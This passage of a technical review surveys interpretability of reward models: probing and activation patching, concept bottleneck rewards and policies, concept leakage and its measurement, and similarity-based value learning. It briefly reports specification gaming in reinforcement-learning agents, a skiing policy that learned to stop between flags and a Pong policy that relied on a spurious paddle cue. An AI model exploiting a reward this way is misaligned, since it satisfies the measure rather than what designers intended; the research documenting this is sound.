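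A slope per unit also doesn't show how much an attribute affects the reward in practice. Suppose confident and hesitant responses normally differ by 0.5 units along the confidence direction, while long and short ones differ by 10 units along the verbosity direction. With Skywork's slopes, the reward would differ by about 0.4 points for confidence and about 9 for verbosity.

On ArmoRM, the cosines ranged only from −0.052 to 0.080. This model has no single reward direction because its weights depend on the prompt, so Nadaf used the average direction of the 19 objectives. The low values may reflect that approximation more than any lack of dependence on the six attributes.

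Adding an irrelevant direction is a useful control. In *Mechanistic Decoding of Cognitive Constructs in Large Language Models* (2026), directions for "relevance" and "superiority" clearly shifted language models' judgments of jealousy, while a direction for weekdays hardly changed them, so the effect isn't simply a result of disturbing the features.

### Swapping activations between two responses

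Activation patching takes the replacement values from a real response. The experimenter runs the reward model on a preferred and a rejected response and stores each component's output. The experimenter then reruns the model on the preferred response, replacing one component's output with the one stored from the rejected response. If the reward drops, the component was necessary for the high score. Swapping in the other direction tests whether the component alone is sufficient to raise the rejected response's reward.

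Nadaf compared patching with attribution, which requires no intervention. Each layer of a language model has an attention sublayer, which brings in information from other tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each token separately. Both add their output to the token's feature vector. Leaving aside the final rescaling, the reward is therefore a sum with one term per sublayer:

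r = w·h_embed + Σ (w·attn_ℓ + w·mlp_ℓ) + b

Here h_embed is the initial vector for the last token, attn_ℓ and mlp_ℓ are the outputs of layer ℓ's sublayers at that token, and b is a constant. Each sublayer's attribution is its term in the equation.

The library's experiments used about 695 preference pairs per model from RewardBench. In the categories for helpfulness, safety and correctness, the final MLP was among the ten largest contributors for at least 192 of 200 pairs in both models. On the Skywork helpfulness pair that Nadaf patched, the last three MLPs had the largest attributions (5.60, 1.90 and 0.91 points of reward) but almost no effect when patched. Patching the MLPs in the first two layers had the largest effects, at 30.31 and 11.53 points.

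Nadaf ranked all 64 sublayers by the size of both quantities and correlated the ranks:

| Category | Skywork | ArmoRM |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | −0.445 | −0.282 |
| Correctness | −0.255 | 0.125 |
| Safety | −0.067 | 0.075 |
| Mean | −0.256 | −0.027 |

Nadaf patched only one preference pair per category, because a full patching run takes about half an hour. Even the strongest of these correlations covers the 64 sublayers on a single pair, so it doesn't show that other pairs would give the same result.

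We should expect some disagreement because attribution measures only what a sublayer contributes directly along the reward direction. The first MLP contributes little directly, but every later layer builds on its output. Nadaf also suggests that late MLPs are redundant, so parallel paths compensate when one MLP changes.

That explanation can't account for the final MLP, because no later sublayer can compensate for a change in its output. Apart from the final rescaling, replacing that output at the last token should change the reward by the difference between the MLP's contributions to the two responses. The low correlations may partly result from how the library aligns texts of different lengths. It matches tokens by position and copies activations only up to the length of the shorter text. If the preferred response is longer, its last token keeps the original activation, and the final MLP's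 output affects the reward only at that token.

Nadaf's practical advice still holds, because attribution and patching measure different things and attribution alone can't support a causal claim. But the comparison concerns sublayers, not human-named attributes, so it doesn't show whether either reward model uses honesty or any other attribute that a probe can read.

### Removing the components behind a probe

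Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, come closer to that question by tracing which components produce a probe's score. They studied two small language models, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, rather than reward models. They described the MLPs' computations with a cross-layer transcoder, which is related to the sparse autoencoder but has features that can affect several later layers.

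For each prompt, they built one graph of the features that contribute to the probe's score and another of the features that contribute to the next token. They then removed the features that appeared only in the probe's graph, only in the token's graph, or in both. The causal tests used 50 prompts per concept. The table gives the results for Gemma:

| Concept | Probe score before | After removing probe-only features | Next token changed | Next token changed after removing shared features |
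|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 102.5 | 41.3 | 0% | 38% |
| Sentiment | 28.3 | −12.1 | 0% | 30% |
| Reasoning | −21.4 | −16.4 | 0% | 17% |
| Truthfulness | 41.9 | 29.8 | 25% | 67% |

Removing the token-only features changed the next token for 92% to 100% of prompts but barely changed the probe scores. On Llama, removing the probe-only features never changed the next token, but Llama's truthfulness probe was only 55% accurate, so there was little to remove for truthfulness.

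Much of what drives a probe's score can therefore be removed without changing the next token. This doesn't show that the model ignores the concept. Palit and colleagues chose the probe-only features because they were missing from the token's graph, so a small effect on the token mostly confirms that the tracing worked. Removing the shared features lowered the toxicity score about as much, to 36.5, and changed the next token for 38% of prompts.

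The measure of behaviour is also coarse. A token can remain the most likely even when its probability has fallen, and toxicity might affect a refusal several sentences later instead of the next word. The same experiment on a reward model would be more sensitive, because even a small effect would change the score.

### Activations that no text would produce

An intervention can change the reward by putting the network into a state that no real response would cause. Nadaf's largest patching effect, 30.31 points, may be an example. The average gap between preferred and rejected responses in that category was 6.4 points, so the swap changed the reward by nearly five times as much as replacing the whole response typically would. Matching tokens by position helps to explain this, because the first MLP's output for "flour" in one recipe may be added to the features for "the" in another, a combination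 that no text produces.

The library includes a check for such cases, although the published comparison used patching without it. The check computes the Mahalanobis distance of a patched activation a from ordinary ones:

D = √((a − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (a − μ))

Here μ is the average of the ordinary activations and Σ is their covariance matrix, so the distance accounts for how much the features normally vary and correlate. The default setting flags distances above 2. But if the activations follow a normal distribution in 4,096 dimensions, even ordinary ones have a distance of about √4,096, or 64, so the threshold, taken literally, would flag almost everything. An experimenter can choose a better threshold by measuring the distances of ordinary responses that were not used to estimate μ and Σ.

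Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) reconstruct activations imperfectly, so using one can shift the reward even when no feature is changed. *SteerRM* (2026) reduces reward models' preference for Markdown formatting by encoding activations with an SAE, setting the formatting features to zero and decoding the result. The fair comparison is between the resulting rewards and those from an unaltered reconstruction. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) largely avoids the problem by subtracting only the chosen features' contributions from the original activations.

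Removal can also make an attribute look less important than it is. In a preliminary check for *Many Are My Names* (2026), removing a single SAE feature rarely changed the behaviour the researchers knew was tied to it. Other features may carry the same information, or the model may recover it from other tokens. The researchers instead added and subtracted each feature's direction, but acknowledged that this also takes the model outside its normal range.

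Another option is to measure how sensitive the output is to very small changes. In *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026) calculated what share of a language model's squared loss gradients lies within the directions that encode a concept. They followed 12 linguistic concepts through the training of two small models. Probes usually became more accurate throughout training, but for several concepts, including parts of speech, the loss became sensitive to the concept early and less sensitive later. So a probe can still read a concept easily after the loss has become less sensitive to it.

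The same calculation would work for a reward. At the last layer, ignoring the final rescaling, the gradient of the reward is w, so an attribute's share is the squared cosine between its direction and w. For Skywork's agreement direction this is about 12%, against an average of 0.02% for a random direction. At earlier layers the gradient depends on the response, so the measure would add information beyond the cosine with w. It doesn't show how the reward responds when an attribute changes a lot.

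### Editing the text

Editing the text avoids unnatural activations, because the model computes all of them from a response that somebody could have written. It also works on models whose internals are secret. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) uses this method to test the reward model CausalRM on mathematics problems. The experimenters change a correct final answer to a wrong one, or a wrong one to the correct one, and leave the rest of the solution unchanged. They record the average change in reward and the share of cases in which the reward moves in the expected direction. CausalRM consistently responds as expected to both edits.

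Even this small edit also creates a mismatch between the final answer and the working above it. Testing both directions helps to separate the effect of the mismatch from the effect of correctness. Suppose the reward falls by 3 points when a correct answer becomes wrong and rises by 1 point when a wrong answer becomes correct. If correctness adds c points and the mismatch subtracts m, then c + m = 3 and c − m = 1, so c is 2 and m is 1. This assumes that each effect is the same size in both directions.

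Attributes such as honesty and confidence are harder to isolate, because changing them usually means rewriting whole sentences. If an edit changes the reward, then the reward depends on something the edit changed. But this doesn't show which internal representation produces the effect, or whether the probe reads that representation.

Comparing text edits with interventions on the features can therefore reveal a badly chosen direction. Nadaf also tested Skywork with edited text, and several results have the opposite sign from those in the table of directions. Adding the verbosity direction raised the reward, but making a response three to four times longer with the same content lowered it. Adding the confidence direction also raised the reward, but replacing a hedged tone with an authoritative one lowered it.

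Agreement shows a similar conflict, since Skywork strongly penalized flattering agreement with a false claim. Nadaf suggests that the model rewards substantive agreement and penalizes flattery. That wouldn't explain the results for verbosity and confidence, where the directions may have picked up the general quality of the examples. But he used only three pairs of texts to test length and two each to test confidence and flattery, so some of the conflicts could be due to chance. Nadaf recommends at least 30 pairs per attribute for a reliable result.

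## What happens when a reward or policy must be computed from named concepts?

A developer can train a reward model to score named concepts such as honesty, using labels for each one, and compute the reward only from those scores, rather than search a finished model for the concepts. This makes some of the reward's errors visible and lets people correct them. However, a score can also carry information unrelated to its concept, and the reward head, which computes the reward from the scores, can learn to use that information.

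### The concept bottleneck

*Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen et al., 2020) gave the design its standard form. A concept predictor g turns the input x into k scores, one for each human-named attribute. A head f then computes the output from these scores alone, so the prediction is f(g(x)). A developer can convert an ordinary network by resizing one layer to k units and adding a penalty for scores that differ from the attribute labels. These labels are needed only during training.

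Koh and colleagues compared three ways to train the two parts:

- Independent training fits g to predict the labels from the input, and fits f to predict the output from the true labels. In use, f receives g's scores instead.
- Sequential training fits g first, then fits f to the scores that g produces.
- Joint training fits both at once by minimizing the output error plus λ times the concept error.

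When λ is close to zero, joint training produces an ordinary network whose named slots have no fixed meaning. When λ is very large, joint training approaches sequential training.

One of their tasks was to grade arthritis in knee X-rays from ten attributes that radiologists rate, such as bone spurs. Another was to identify 200 bird species from 112 attributes, such as wing colour. The X-ray error below is a root mean square error on a scale from 0 to 3.

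| Training | What the head learns from | Can output errors change the concept scores? | X-ray error | Birds misidentified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | True labels | No | 0.435 | 24.0% |
| Sequential | Predicted scores | No | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Joint | Predicted scores | Yes | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| Ordinary network | No named concepts | – | 0.441 | 17.5% |

The bottleneck did not worsen predictions on X-rays, but it lowered accuracy on birds by 2.4 to 6.8 percentage points. Its own scores got about 3% of the bird attributes wrong, compared with 9.3% for linear probes on the ordinary network.

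A bottleneck makes interventions simple because a person can overwrite one score and see how the output changes. Correcting two of the ten X-ray attributes reduced the error from more than 0.4 to about 0.3.

To test generalization, Koh and colleagues also pasted each bird species onto its own type of background for training, then reassigned the backgrounds for testing. The ordinary network misidentified 62.7% of the birds, and the bottleneck models misidentified between 48.2% and 49.6%. Many species share an attribute such as a black wing, so the training images show it against many backgrounds, and the concept predictor is less likely to rely on any of them. The bottleneck models still made about twice as many errors as on ordinary photographs. Koh and colleagues caution that the benefit depends on which concepts a developer chooses and how the test data differ from the training data.

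### ArmoRM

Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) applied a similar idea to language-model rewards in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*. Their model is ArmoRM, one of the two that Nadaf later tested. They took an 8-billion-parameter Llama-3 reward model already trained on comparisons, froze its encoder, and fitted a linear layer to predict 19 ratings, which they call objectives. These include helpfulness, honesty, verbosity, safety and the readability of code. The ratings come from eight datasets, and no response has all 19, so training ignores the missing ones.

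A small gating network then takes the prompt as input and gives each objective a nonnegative weight, with the weights adding up to one. It can give more weight to safety when a prompt invites a dangerous answer, and more to helpfulness when the prompt is a mathematics problem. Because the weights don't depend on the response, the reward for any one prompt is a fixed weighted sum that a person can inspect.

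Wang and colleagues found that most of the objectives correlated strongly with verbosity. A sum with no negative weights would therefore favour long answers, so they adjusted each score:

r′_i = r_i − λ_i · r_verbosity

They chose each λ_i so that the adjusted score had zero correlation with verbosity on UltraFeedback, a large collection of rated chatbot answers. Zero correlation over a whole dataset doesn't rule out a correlation within part of it. An adjusted score could still favour long answers to coding questions if it disfavoured them elsewhere.

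ArmoRM scored 89.0 on the original RewardBench, compared with 83.6 for the reward model that supplied its encoder. Most of the gain came from difficult chat comparisons and reasoning. ArmoRM was also trained further on more than half a million rated examples and ten sets of comparisons, including mathematics and code, so its higher score doesn't show that named concepts improve a reward. In Zhang and colleagues' comparison on the newer RewardBench 2, ArmoRM scored lower than a conventional reward model of similar size.

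### CB-RM

The concept bottleneck reward model, or CB-RM, is partly a response to ArmoRM. Laguna, Kobalczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Modeling with Active Concept Bottlenecks*, criticize ArmoRM on several grounds:

- It includes near-duplicate concepts.
- Its concept labels are unevenly distributed across datasets.
- Its encoder had already learned from the same preference data.
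- Its evaluation doesn't check the individual concepts.
- It assumes that all the concept labels are available.

The first two criticisms have some merit. ArmoRM has one helpfulness score based on ratings by about 200 people and another based on ratings by GPT-4. Its only explicit safety labels come from a single dataset, so its safety score might partly reflect that dataset's style. The last criticism seems too strong, since ArmoRM's training allows for missing ratings. But CB-RM's main contribution is a way to decide which missing labels are worth collecting, which Wang and colleagues don't offer.

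CB-RM has ten concepts: helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity, verbosity, instruction following, truthfulness, honesty, safety and readability. For each response, it predicts a Gaussian for every concept, with a mean μ for the score and a variance σ² for the uncertainty. A second network turns the prompt into ten weights, and the reward is the weighted sum of the scores. The difference between two responses on a concept has mean μ − μ′ and variance σ² + σ′². Suppose the honesty means are 0.8 and 0.5 and both variances are 0.08. The difference then has a mean of 0.3 and a standard deviation of 0.4, which gives a probability of about 77% that the first response is more honest.

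Labelling every pair of responses on ten concepts is expensive, so CB-RM requests the labels with the highest expected information gain. This is the amount by which the model expects a label to reduce its uncertainty about its own parameters:

gain = entropy of the average prediction − average entropy of the predictions

The averages run over versions of the model that are all plausible given the data so far. If half of these versions give a 90% chance that response A is more honest and the other half give 10%, the average prediction is 50%, with an entropy of 1 bit. Each version alone has an entropy of only 0.47 bits, so the gain is 0.53 bits, because the label will show which versions are wrong. If every version says 50%, the gain is zero. The pair is simply a close call, and its label would teach the model nothing. (The paper prints the two terms in the opposite order, which would make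 every gain zero or negative. This is presumably a slip.)

Laguna and colleagues tested CB-RM on UltraFeedback, which has about 64,000 prompts with four responses each. GPT-4o supplied the concept labels by judging which of two responses was better on each concept. In curves averaged over five runs, concept accuracy rose fastest when the model chose labels by expected information gain. The next best method combined a concept's uncertainty with its influence on the reward, while choosing by uncertainty alone made little difference. Accuracy in predicting preferences was about the same for every method, so learning the concepts faster did not improve the reward's rankings.

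Laguna and colleagues computed the preferences in this experiment as a linear combination of GPT-4o's ten concept scores, rather than collecting independent human choices. The ten concepts account for these preferences by construction, so the experiment can't show whether they would account for what people want. The paper also reports no comparison of CB-RM with an unconstrained reward model and no policy trained against CB-RM.

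The benefit of additional concept labels also depended on the encoder. The main experiment used features from Llama-2-7B, which came out before UltraFeedback. With features from the newer Llama-3-8B, additional labels brought little or no improvement, because the features already had strong linear correlations with the concepts. Laguna and colleagues suspect that Llama-3's training data included UltraFeedback. Llama-3 may also be a better encoder, and the experiment doesn't separate the two explanations.

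Mistakes by GPT-4o are another risk. *Addressing Concept Mislabeling in Concept Bottleneck Models Through Preference Optimization* (Penaloza, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found in experiments on image classifiers that wrong concept labels reduced a bottleneck's performance by 25% in some cases. It proposes a training loss that treats the given labels as better than the model's own guesses, but not necessarily correct.

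### A Pong player that ignores the ball

Developers can put a concept bottleneck in the policy instead of the reward. Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, built such policies, called SCoBots, for nine Atari games. One layer lists the objects on the screen and their positions. Another computes relations between them, such as distance and speed. A decision tree then uses these relations to choose the action. With some human guidance, SCoBots scored at least as well as ordinary deep networks in all nine games.

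In Pong, the player moves a paddle to hit a ball past an opponent. The decision tree showed that an unguided SCoBot based its moves on the vertical distance between the two paddles and largely ignored the ball. Relying on the opponent's paddle, a spurious correlate, worked because the game makes that paddle follow the ball, and their vertical positions have a correlation of 0.996. When the researchers made the opponent invisible, the policy did no better than random play.

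Ordinary deep networks failed in the same way, but the usual explanations of their decisions had not revealed the problem. Importance maps, which show the parts of an image that influence a decision, had highlighted the ball as well as both paddles. With the SCoBot, the researchers could see the problem in the tree and fix it by removing the opponent from the list of objects. The resulting policy could play both versions of the game.

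The SCoBot's concepts were accurate, so the problem didn't come from hidden information in a concept's score. The case shows that a policy can rely on the wrong concept even when every concept matches its name. Fixing it also required someone who knew that the ball matters and the opponent's paddle doesn't.

Rewards that people write from named concepts can also produce unintended behavior. In a skiing game, Delfosse and colleagues added a reward based on the player's horizontal distance from the next two flags, to encourage the policy to ski between them. The policy learned to stop between the flags. Adding a reward for speed solved the problem.

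SCoBots used a nearly perfect list of objects taken from the game's memory. When a simulated detector missed 5% of objects and misplaced the others by a few pixels, a version with a neural network in place of the decision tree still learned comparable policies in every game except one. *Interpretable end-to-end Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning agents* (2024) describes agents that learn to extract the objects without labels.

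### Fewer labels for a changing policy

Where no game memory supplies the concepts, someone has to label them. An earlier method for concept-based policies used between 1 million and 15 million labels per task. Ye, Milani and colleagues (2024), in *LICORICE*, reduced this to between 300 and 5,000 and still came close to the maximum reward in all five of their test environments. Their method repeats four steps:

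1. Run the current policy and collect a varied sample of the situations it encounters.
2. Request labels for those on which several concept predictors disagree most.
3. Train the concept predictor on all the labels so far, then freeze it.
4. Train the part of the policy that chooses actions from the concepts.

Collecting labels over several rounds matters because a better policy reaches situations that an early policy never does. In a pole-balancing task, a version that used all its labels in one round got only 53% of the maximum reward. The same shift occurs when a policy is trained against a reward model, so concept labels collected at the start may not cover the optimized policy's responses.

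Ye and colleagues also tried GPT-4o as the labeller. The policies then reached 83% and 88% of the maximum reward in two simple grid worlds, but less than 25% in the other three environments, where GPT-4o had to estimate exact positions or speeds. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so newer models may do better. These experiments don't test how well GPT-4o can judge honesty and coherence, which is the comparable question for CB-RM.

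### How a verbosity score can carry honesty

Concept leakage occurs when information other than the named attribute passes through its slot. Suppose a reward model has slots for verbosity and complexity but none for honesty. In its training data the verbose responses are also the complex ones, and people always prefer the honest response. The reward is 100 times the verbosity score minus 100 times the complexity score:

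| Response | Verbosity score | Complexity score | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verbose, honest | 0.64 | 0.60 | 4 |
| Verbose, dishonest | 0.61 | 0.60 | 1 |
| Concise, honest | 0.34 | 0.30 | 4 |
| Concise, dishonest | 0.31 | 0.30 | 1 |

Both concepts pass the usual test, since each slot classifies all four responses correctly if a score above 0.5 counts as "yes." The reward also predicts the preferences well, since a lead of three points gives the honest response a 95% chance of winning. But the reward depends only on honesty, even though the weights suggest that the model rewards verbosity and penalizes complexity. The verbosity score is 0.03 higher for honest responses, and the head has learned to cancel the rest of the score and magnify this difference.

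Now suppose an auditor corrects the verbosity scores by hand, setting them to 1 for verbose responses and 0 for concise ones. Both verbose responses get a reward of 40 and both concise ones get −30. The verbosity scores are now correct, but the reward depends only on verbosity, so a verbose, dishonest response gets a higher reward than a concise, honest one. If the auditor corrects the complexity scores as well, all four responses get a reward of zero.

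Something similar happened with one of Koh and colleagues' X-ray models, which they trained jointly with a λ of only 0.01. Replacing its scores with the true values slightly increased its error. Leakage could explain this, but a head that learned from predicted scores may also never have been trained on exact labels, so correct values can increase its error even when nothing has leaked. In independent training, the head learns from exact labels. That version did slightly worse than the others before any corrections, but had the lowest error once all ten concepts were correct.

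### Three causes

Soft scores make leakage possible because they can take any value, while the label is only yes or no. A score can vary widely without changing the answer it represents, and that variation can carry other information.

When the list of concepts is incomplete, leakage can improve a reward model's predictions. Computing a reward from named concepts assumes that once their true values are known, the input provides no further information about the output. This assumption fails if preferences depend on honesty but honesty is not on the list. The model can then improve its predictions only through leakage, by encoding information about honesty in another concept's value.

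Joint training lets errors in the output change the concept scores. In the example, changing the two verbose responses' scores from 0.625 each to 0.64 and 0.61 raises the average logistic penalty for the verbosity label by only about 0.0003 but lowers the Bradley–Terry penalty from 0.69 to 0.05. Training that gives the two penalties equal weight, CB-RM's default, would strongly favour this change.

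Sequential training does not create this pressure, but the head can still learn to use any extra information the scores happen to contain. Under independent training, the head is never trained on soft scores, so it can't learn to decode them.

### Early evidence

Soon after Koh and colleagues' paper, Margeloiu and colleagues demonstrated leakage in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021). They trained models with only one concept and compared them with a head that received the concept's true value. Independent and sequential models predicted the output about as well as this head, but the joint model's concept slot carried additional information about the output, so it was not really a bottleneck.

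*Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues, 2025) summarizes two other early studies. Mahinpei and colleagues (2021) showed that leakage occurs even when the concepts are hard, meaning that each score must be exactly 0 or 1, although it is then weaker. Havasi and colleagues (2022) confirmed that leakage arises when the listed concepts don't fully account for the output.

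A hard score can leak even though thresholding makes the two verbose responses in the example identical. Its errors can carry information. If honesty slightly raises the verbosity score, borderline concise responses will cross the threshold more often when they are honest. A concise response wrongly scored as verbose is then weak evidence of honesty, and a head with a hundred slots can combine many such clues.

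There is also some evidence of leakage in policies. *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior* (2023) reports that performance fell very slightly when researchers replaced agents' concept estimates with the true values, and interprets this as a sign of some leakage. Such a small drop might also have occurred because the agents were not used to exact values.

### Measuring leakage

Makonnen and colleagues define leakage as the information that the predicted scores ĉ contain about the output y beyond what the true concepts c contain:

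leakage = I(y; ĉ | c) = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c)

H(y | c) is the average uncertainty about the output given the true concepts, and H(y | ĉ, c) is the average uncertainty given both the true concepts and the scores. In the four-response example, let y be whether people approve of a response. The true labels for verbosity and complexity don't help predict approval, which leaves 1 bit of uncertainty. The scores remove all of it, so the leakage is 1 bit, even though concept accuracy is perfect.

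In practice, an experimenter has to estimate both quantities. Makonnen and colleagues train one classifier to predict the output from the true concepts and another to predict it from the true concepts and the scores together. Their estimate is the difference between the two classifiers' average logarithmic losses. The classifiers' predicted probabilities need to match how often the predictions are right, because overconfidence distorts the losses.

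The researchers tested the measure on artificial data with a controlled amount of extra information in the scores. Reducing that information lowered the estimates, as it should. The estimates were most reliable with XGBoost, a method based on decision trees. A few estimates were negative, which the true quantity can't be. Preliminary tests on jointly trained bottlenecks also gave the expected pattern. These experiments support using the measure to compare models, but they don't establish that an individual estimate, such as 0.2 bits, is accurate.

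*Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini et al., 2025) defines two kinds of score. The concepts-task score measures how much more information a learned concept carries about the output than its true label does. The interconcept score measures how much more it carries about the other concepts. Both can be computed for individual concepts, so they can show which slot is responsible for leakage. If the example had a slot for honesty, the interconcept score would show that the verbosity slot also carried information about honesty.

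### What the remedies cost

The most direct way to reduce leakage is to pass less information to the head. Koh and colleagues' joint bird model normally passes unbounded scores to its head. When they converted these scores to probabilities between 0 and 1, error rose from 19.9% to 22.4%, but correcting concepts by hand became more effective. Independent training, in which the head learns from labels of exactly 0 or 1, had an error of 24.0%. These two safer designs therefore had error rates 2.5 and 4.1 percentage points higher than the original joint model. Reduced leakage probably doesn't explain all of this difference, since Koh and colleagues suspect that converting scores to probabilities also makes training harder. *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models* (2023) describes the same trade-off: joint training improves initial accuracy but makes corrections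 less effective.

That paper also describes a method from Havasi and colleagues, which treats each soft score as a probability, draws random sets of zeros and ones from these probabilities, and averages the head's predictions. In the example, the average reward would still be 4 for an honest response and 1 for a dishonest one, but the reward from a single draw would have a standard deviation of about 69 points if the slots are drawn separately. Even with 100 draws per response, the difference between two average rewards would have a standard error of nearly 10 points, so a head trained on such draws has little chance of learning to use a three-point difference.

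A side channel takes the opposite approach by giving the head a direct route to the input alongside the named concepts. Preferences that depend on an unlisted attribute then no longer have to be encoded in another concept's slot, which can preserve accuracy when the list is incomplete. But Koh and colleagues point out that the side channel may also carry the named concepts, in which case correcting a slot no longer removes the original error. If the side channel also represents honesty, for example, setting the honesty score to zero changes only part of honesty's effect on the reward. They suggest restricting the side channel or training it not to duplicate the concepts, but they did not test either.

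Developers can also penalize leakage during training. The simplest way is to increase λ, which strengthens the penalty when a score departs from its label. The 0.0003 in the example shows that λ would have to be very large to prevent small departures. A developer could instead add an estimate of leakage to the training loss, but the concept predictor might then learn to encode information in a form that the estimating classifier can't detect. ArmoRM's verbosity adjustment is a narrower penalty, since it removes only one attribute and works only if that attribute has a name. Any successful penalty also removes information that helped to predict preferences, so accuracy should fall unless the developer adds the missing concept to the list.

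### Has anyone measured it in a reward model?

It is unclear whether anyone has measured concept leakage in a reward model. Neither Wang and colleagues nor Laguna and colleagues report measuring it in their own models. Laguna and colleagues name leakage as a risk, and two of them also worked on Makonnen and colleagues' measure of it. But Laguna and colleagues' experiments track only concept accuracy and preference accuracy, which can both be perfect even when a concept slot leaks information.

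Both models have features that could permit leakage. CB-RM uses soft scores and joint training, but its artificial preferences depend only on the ten concepts, which gives some protection that human preferences would remove. ArmoRM's concept scores don't change when the gating network learns from preferences, so that training doesn't directly encourage leakage. However, its verbosity adjustment subtracts one soft score from another, the same operation that uncovered honesty in the four-response example. Its training also multiplies the result by a factor that starts at 100, which can make small differences matter.

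An experimenter could adapt Makonnen and colleagues' measure by fitting one Bradley–Terry model to the differences in the true concept labels and another to the labels and the predicted scores together. If adding the scores improves predictions of human preferences on new pairs, the scores contain information missing from the labels. The improvement might be harmless, though. CB-RM's labels record only which response is more honest, while its scores can also reflect how much more honest it is. The measure would count this extra information about honesty as leakage. It would also count a correct score as leakage when GPT-4o mislabels the pair. The test therefore needs graded labels from people, at least for a sample of the responses.

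## Do models with more human-like similarity structure learn human values better?

*Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values* (Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths, 2024) is the most direct test so far. It gave simulated learners the similarity judgments of 20 language models. Learners with more human-like judgments were generally better at picking actions that people rate highly, including actions they had never received feedback on. But the experiment covers only 50 short descriptions of actions, the language models are now old, and the reported statistics probably overstate the certainty of the result.

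### Fifty actions and ten values

The actions come from the justice section of ETHICS, a public dataset of everyday moral situations. They include stealing a quarter from a shopkeeper, refusing to pay for a taxi ride and buying a cup of coffee. Two hundred people rated how similar pairs of actions are, giving each of the 1,225 pairs more than 20 ratings. Another 200 people rated the actions from 0 to 100 on one of ten values, with 20 people per value. Wynn and colleagues use "value" loosely, since the ten include difficulty and enjoyability as well as morality and honesty.

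Sixteen of the 20 models were embedding models, which turn a text into a vector. The other four were versions of GPT, which rated the relatedness of each pair when prompted. Wynn and colleagues measured representational alignment as the rank correlation between a model's similarities and people's. This alignment ranged from 0.063 for Doc2Vec, an early embedding model, to 0.396 for GPT-4.

Each model's similarity matrix then served as a fixed kernel, a function that tells a learner how similar any two items are. The learner could change its estimates of the actions' values but not the similarities. This resembles freezing a reward model's encoder and training only the reward head. Each run had two phases:

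1. In the learning phase, the learner made 1,000 choices, each from ten actions drawn at random from a set of 25. After each choice, it received people's average rating of the action plus a little noise, and updated its estimates.
2. In the test phase, it made choices in the same way from the other 25 actions, without any further updates.

Wynn and colleagues ran this 100 times per model. They recorded the average reward and the number of "bad" choices, meaning actions that people rated below 50.

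### The kernel argument

They also give a mathematical reason to expect the result. It uses Gaussian process regression, which predicts the value of a new item from the values of similar ones:

ŷ = k*ᵀ K⁻¹ y

Here y contains the ratings of the actions already seen, K contains the similarities among those actions, and k* contains their similarities to the new action. The method treats these similarities as covariances, which measure how strongly two values vary together. Multiplying by K⁻¹ keeps near-duplicates from counting twice.

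Suppose there are two rated actions, each with a variance of 1 and a covariance of c with the other, and the new action has the same covariance c* with both. The formula then simplifies to

ŷ = c*(y₁ + y₂) / (1 + c)

If the ratings are 1 and 0.8, c is 0.5 and c* is 0.6, the prediction is 0.6 × 1.8 / 1.5, or 0.72. If a learner uses 0.3 for c* instead, its prediction falls by 0.36, to 0.36. An equally large error in c changes the prediction less. Using 0.2 for c raises it by 0.18, to 0.90, and using 0.8 lowers it by 0.12, to 0.60.

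Wynn and colleagues conclude that mistakes about how new actions relate to old ones do more harm than equal mistakes about how the old ones relate to each other. With two rated actions, this can't fail as long as no similarity is negative. They then extend the conclusion to any number of actions, but the formula they print for this case gives 2.88 instead of 0.72 in the example above. The correct formula for n rated actions with equal covariances is

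ŷ = c* · Σy / (1 + (n − 1)c)

The conclusion doesn't always hold under this formula. One counterexample has 25 rated actions, as in the experiment, with an average rating of 0.9, c at 0.5 and c* at 0.4. Lowering c* by 0.3 then shifts the prediction by 0.52, while lowering c by 0.3 shifts it by 0.86. These calculations assume that a learner makes the same mistake about every pair, which real models don't do.

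Wynn and colleagues connect such mistakes to the alignment score by treating the entries of each matrix as independent random numbers with the same mean and variance. The typical difference between a human and a model entry is then σ√(2(1 − ρ)), where σ is the standard deviation of the entries and ρ is the correlation between the matrices. This gives 1.37σ for Doc2Vec (ρ = 0.063) and 1.10σ for GPT-4 (ρ = 0.396), so by this measure GPT-4's mistakes are only about a fifth smaller.

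The argument's most important assumption is that error means the difference between a learner's prediction and that of a learner with the human kernel, not the difference from people's actual ratings. So it shows that a model with human-like similarities will generalize as the human similarities would, but not that those similarities suit the value in question. If people group actions mainly by topic, a model that copies their similarity judgments perfectly may still generalize badly about honesty.

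### What the learners did

The table gives the rank correlations between alignment and average reward in the test phase. Wynn and colleagues calculated alignment for all pairs of actions, for pairs within the learning set, and for pairs of one seen and one unseen action.

| Value | All pairs | Seen–seen pairs | Seen–unseen pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morality | 0.631 | 0.497 | 0.770 |
| Integrity | 0.610 | 0.526 | 0.771 |
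| Loyalty | 0.598 | 0.446 | 0.747 |
| Social status | 0.550 | 0.418 | 0.732 |
| Compassion | 0.533 | 0.537 | 0.691 |
| Popularity | 0.453 | 0.403 | 0.623 |
| Honesty | 0.405 | 0.347 | 0.601 |
| Fairness | 0.353 | 0.345 | 0.573 |
| Enjoyability | 0.225 | 0.274 | 0.496 |
| Difficulty | −0.241 | −0.475 | −0.063 |

More human-like models learned every value better except difficulty. Agreement on the pairs linking seen and unseen actions was the best predictor for all nine values, as expected from the two-action argument. It was a better predictor than agreement on the whole matrix, which includes those pairs. To predict how a reward will extend to new cases, it therefore makes sense to check the similarities between those cases and the training cases.

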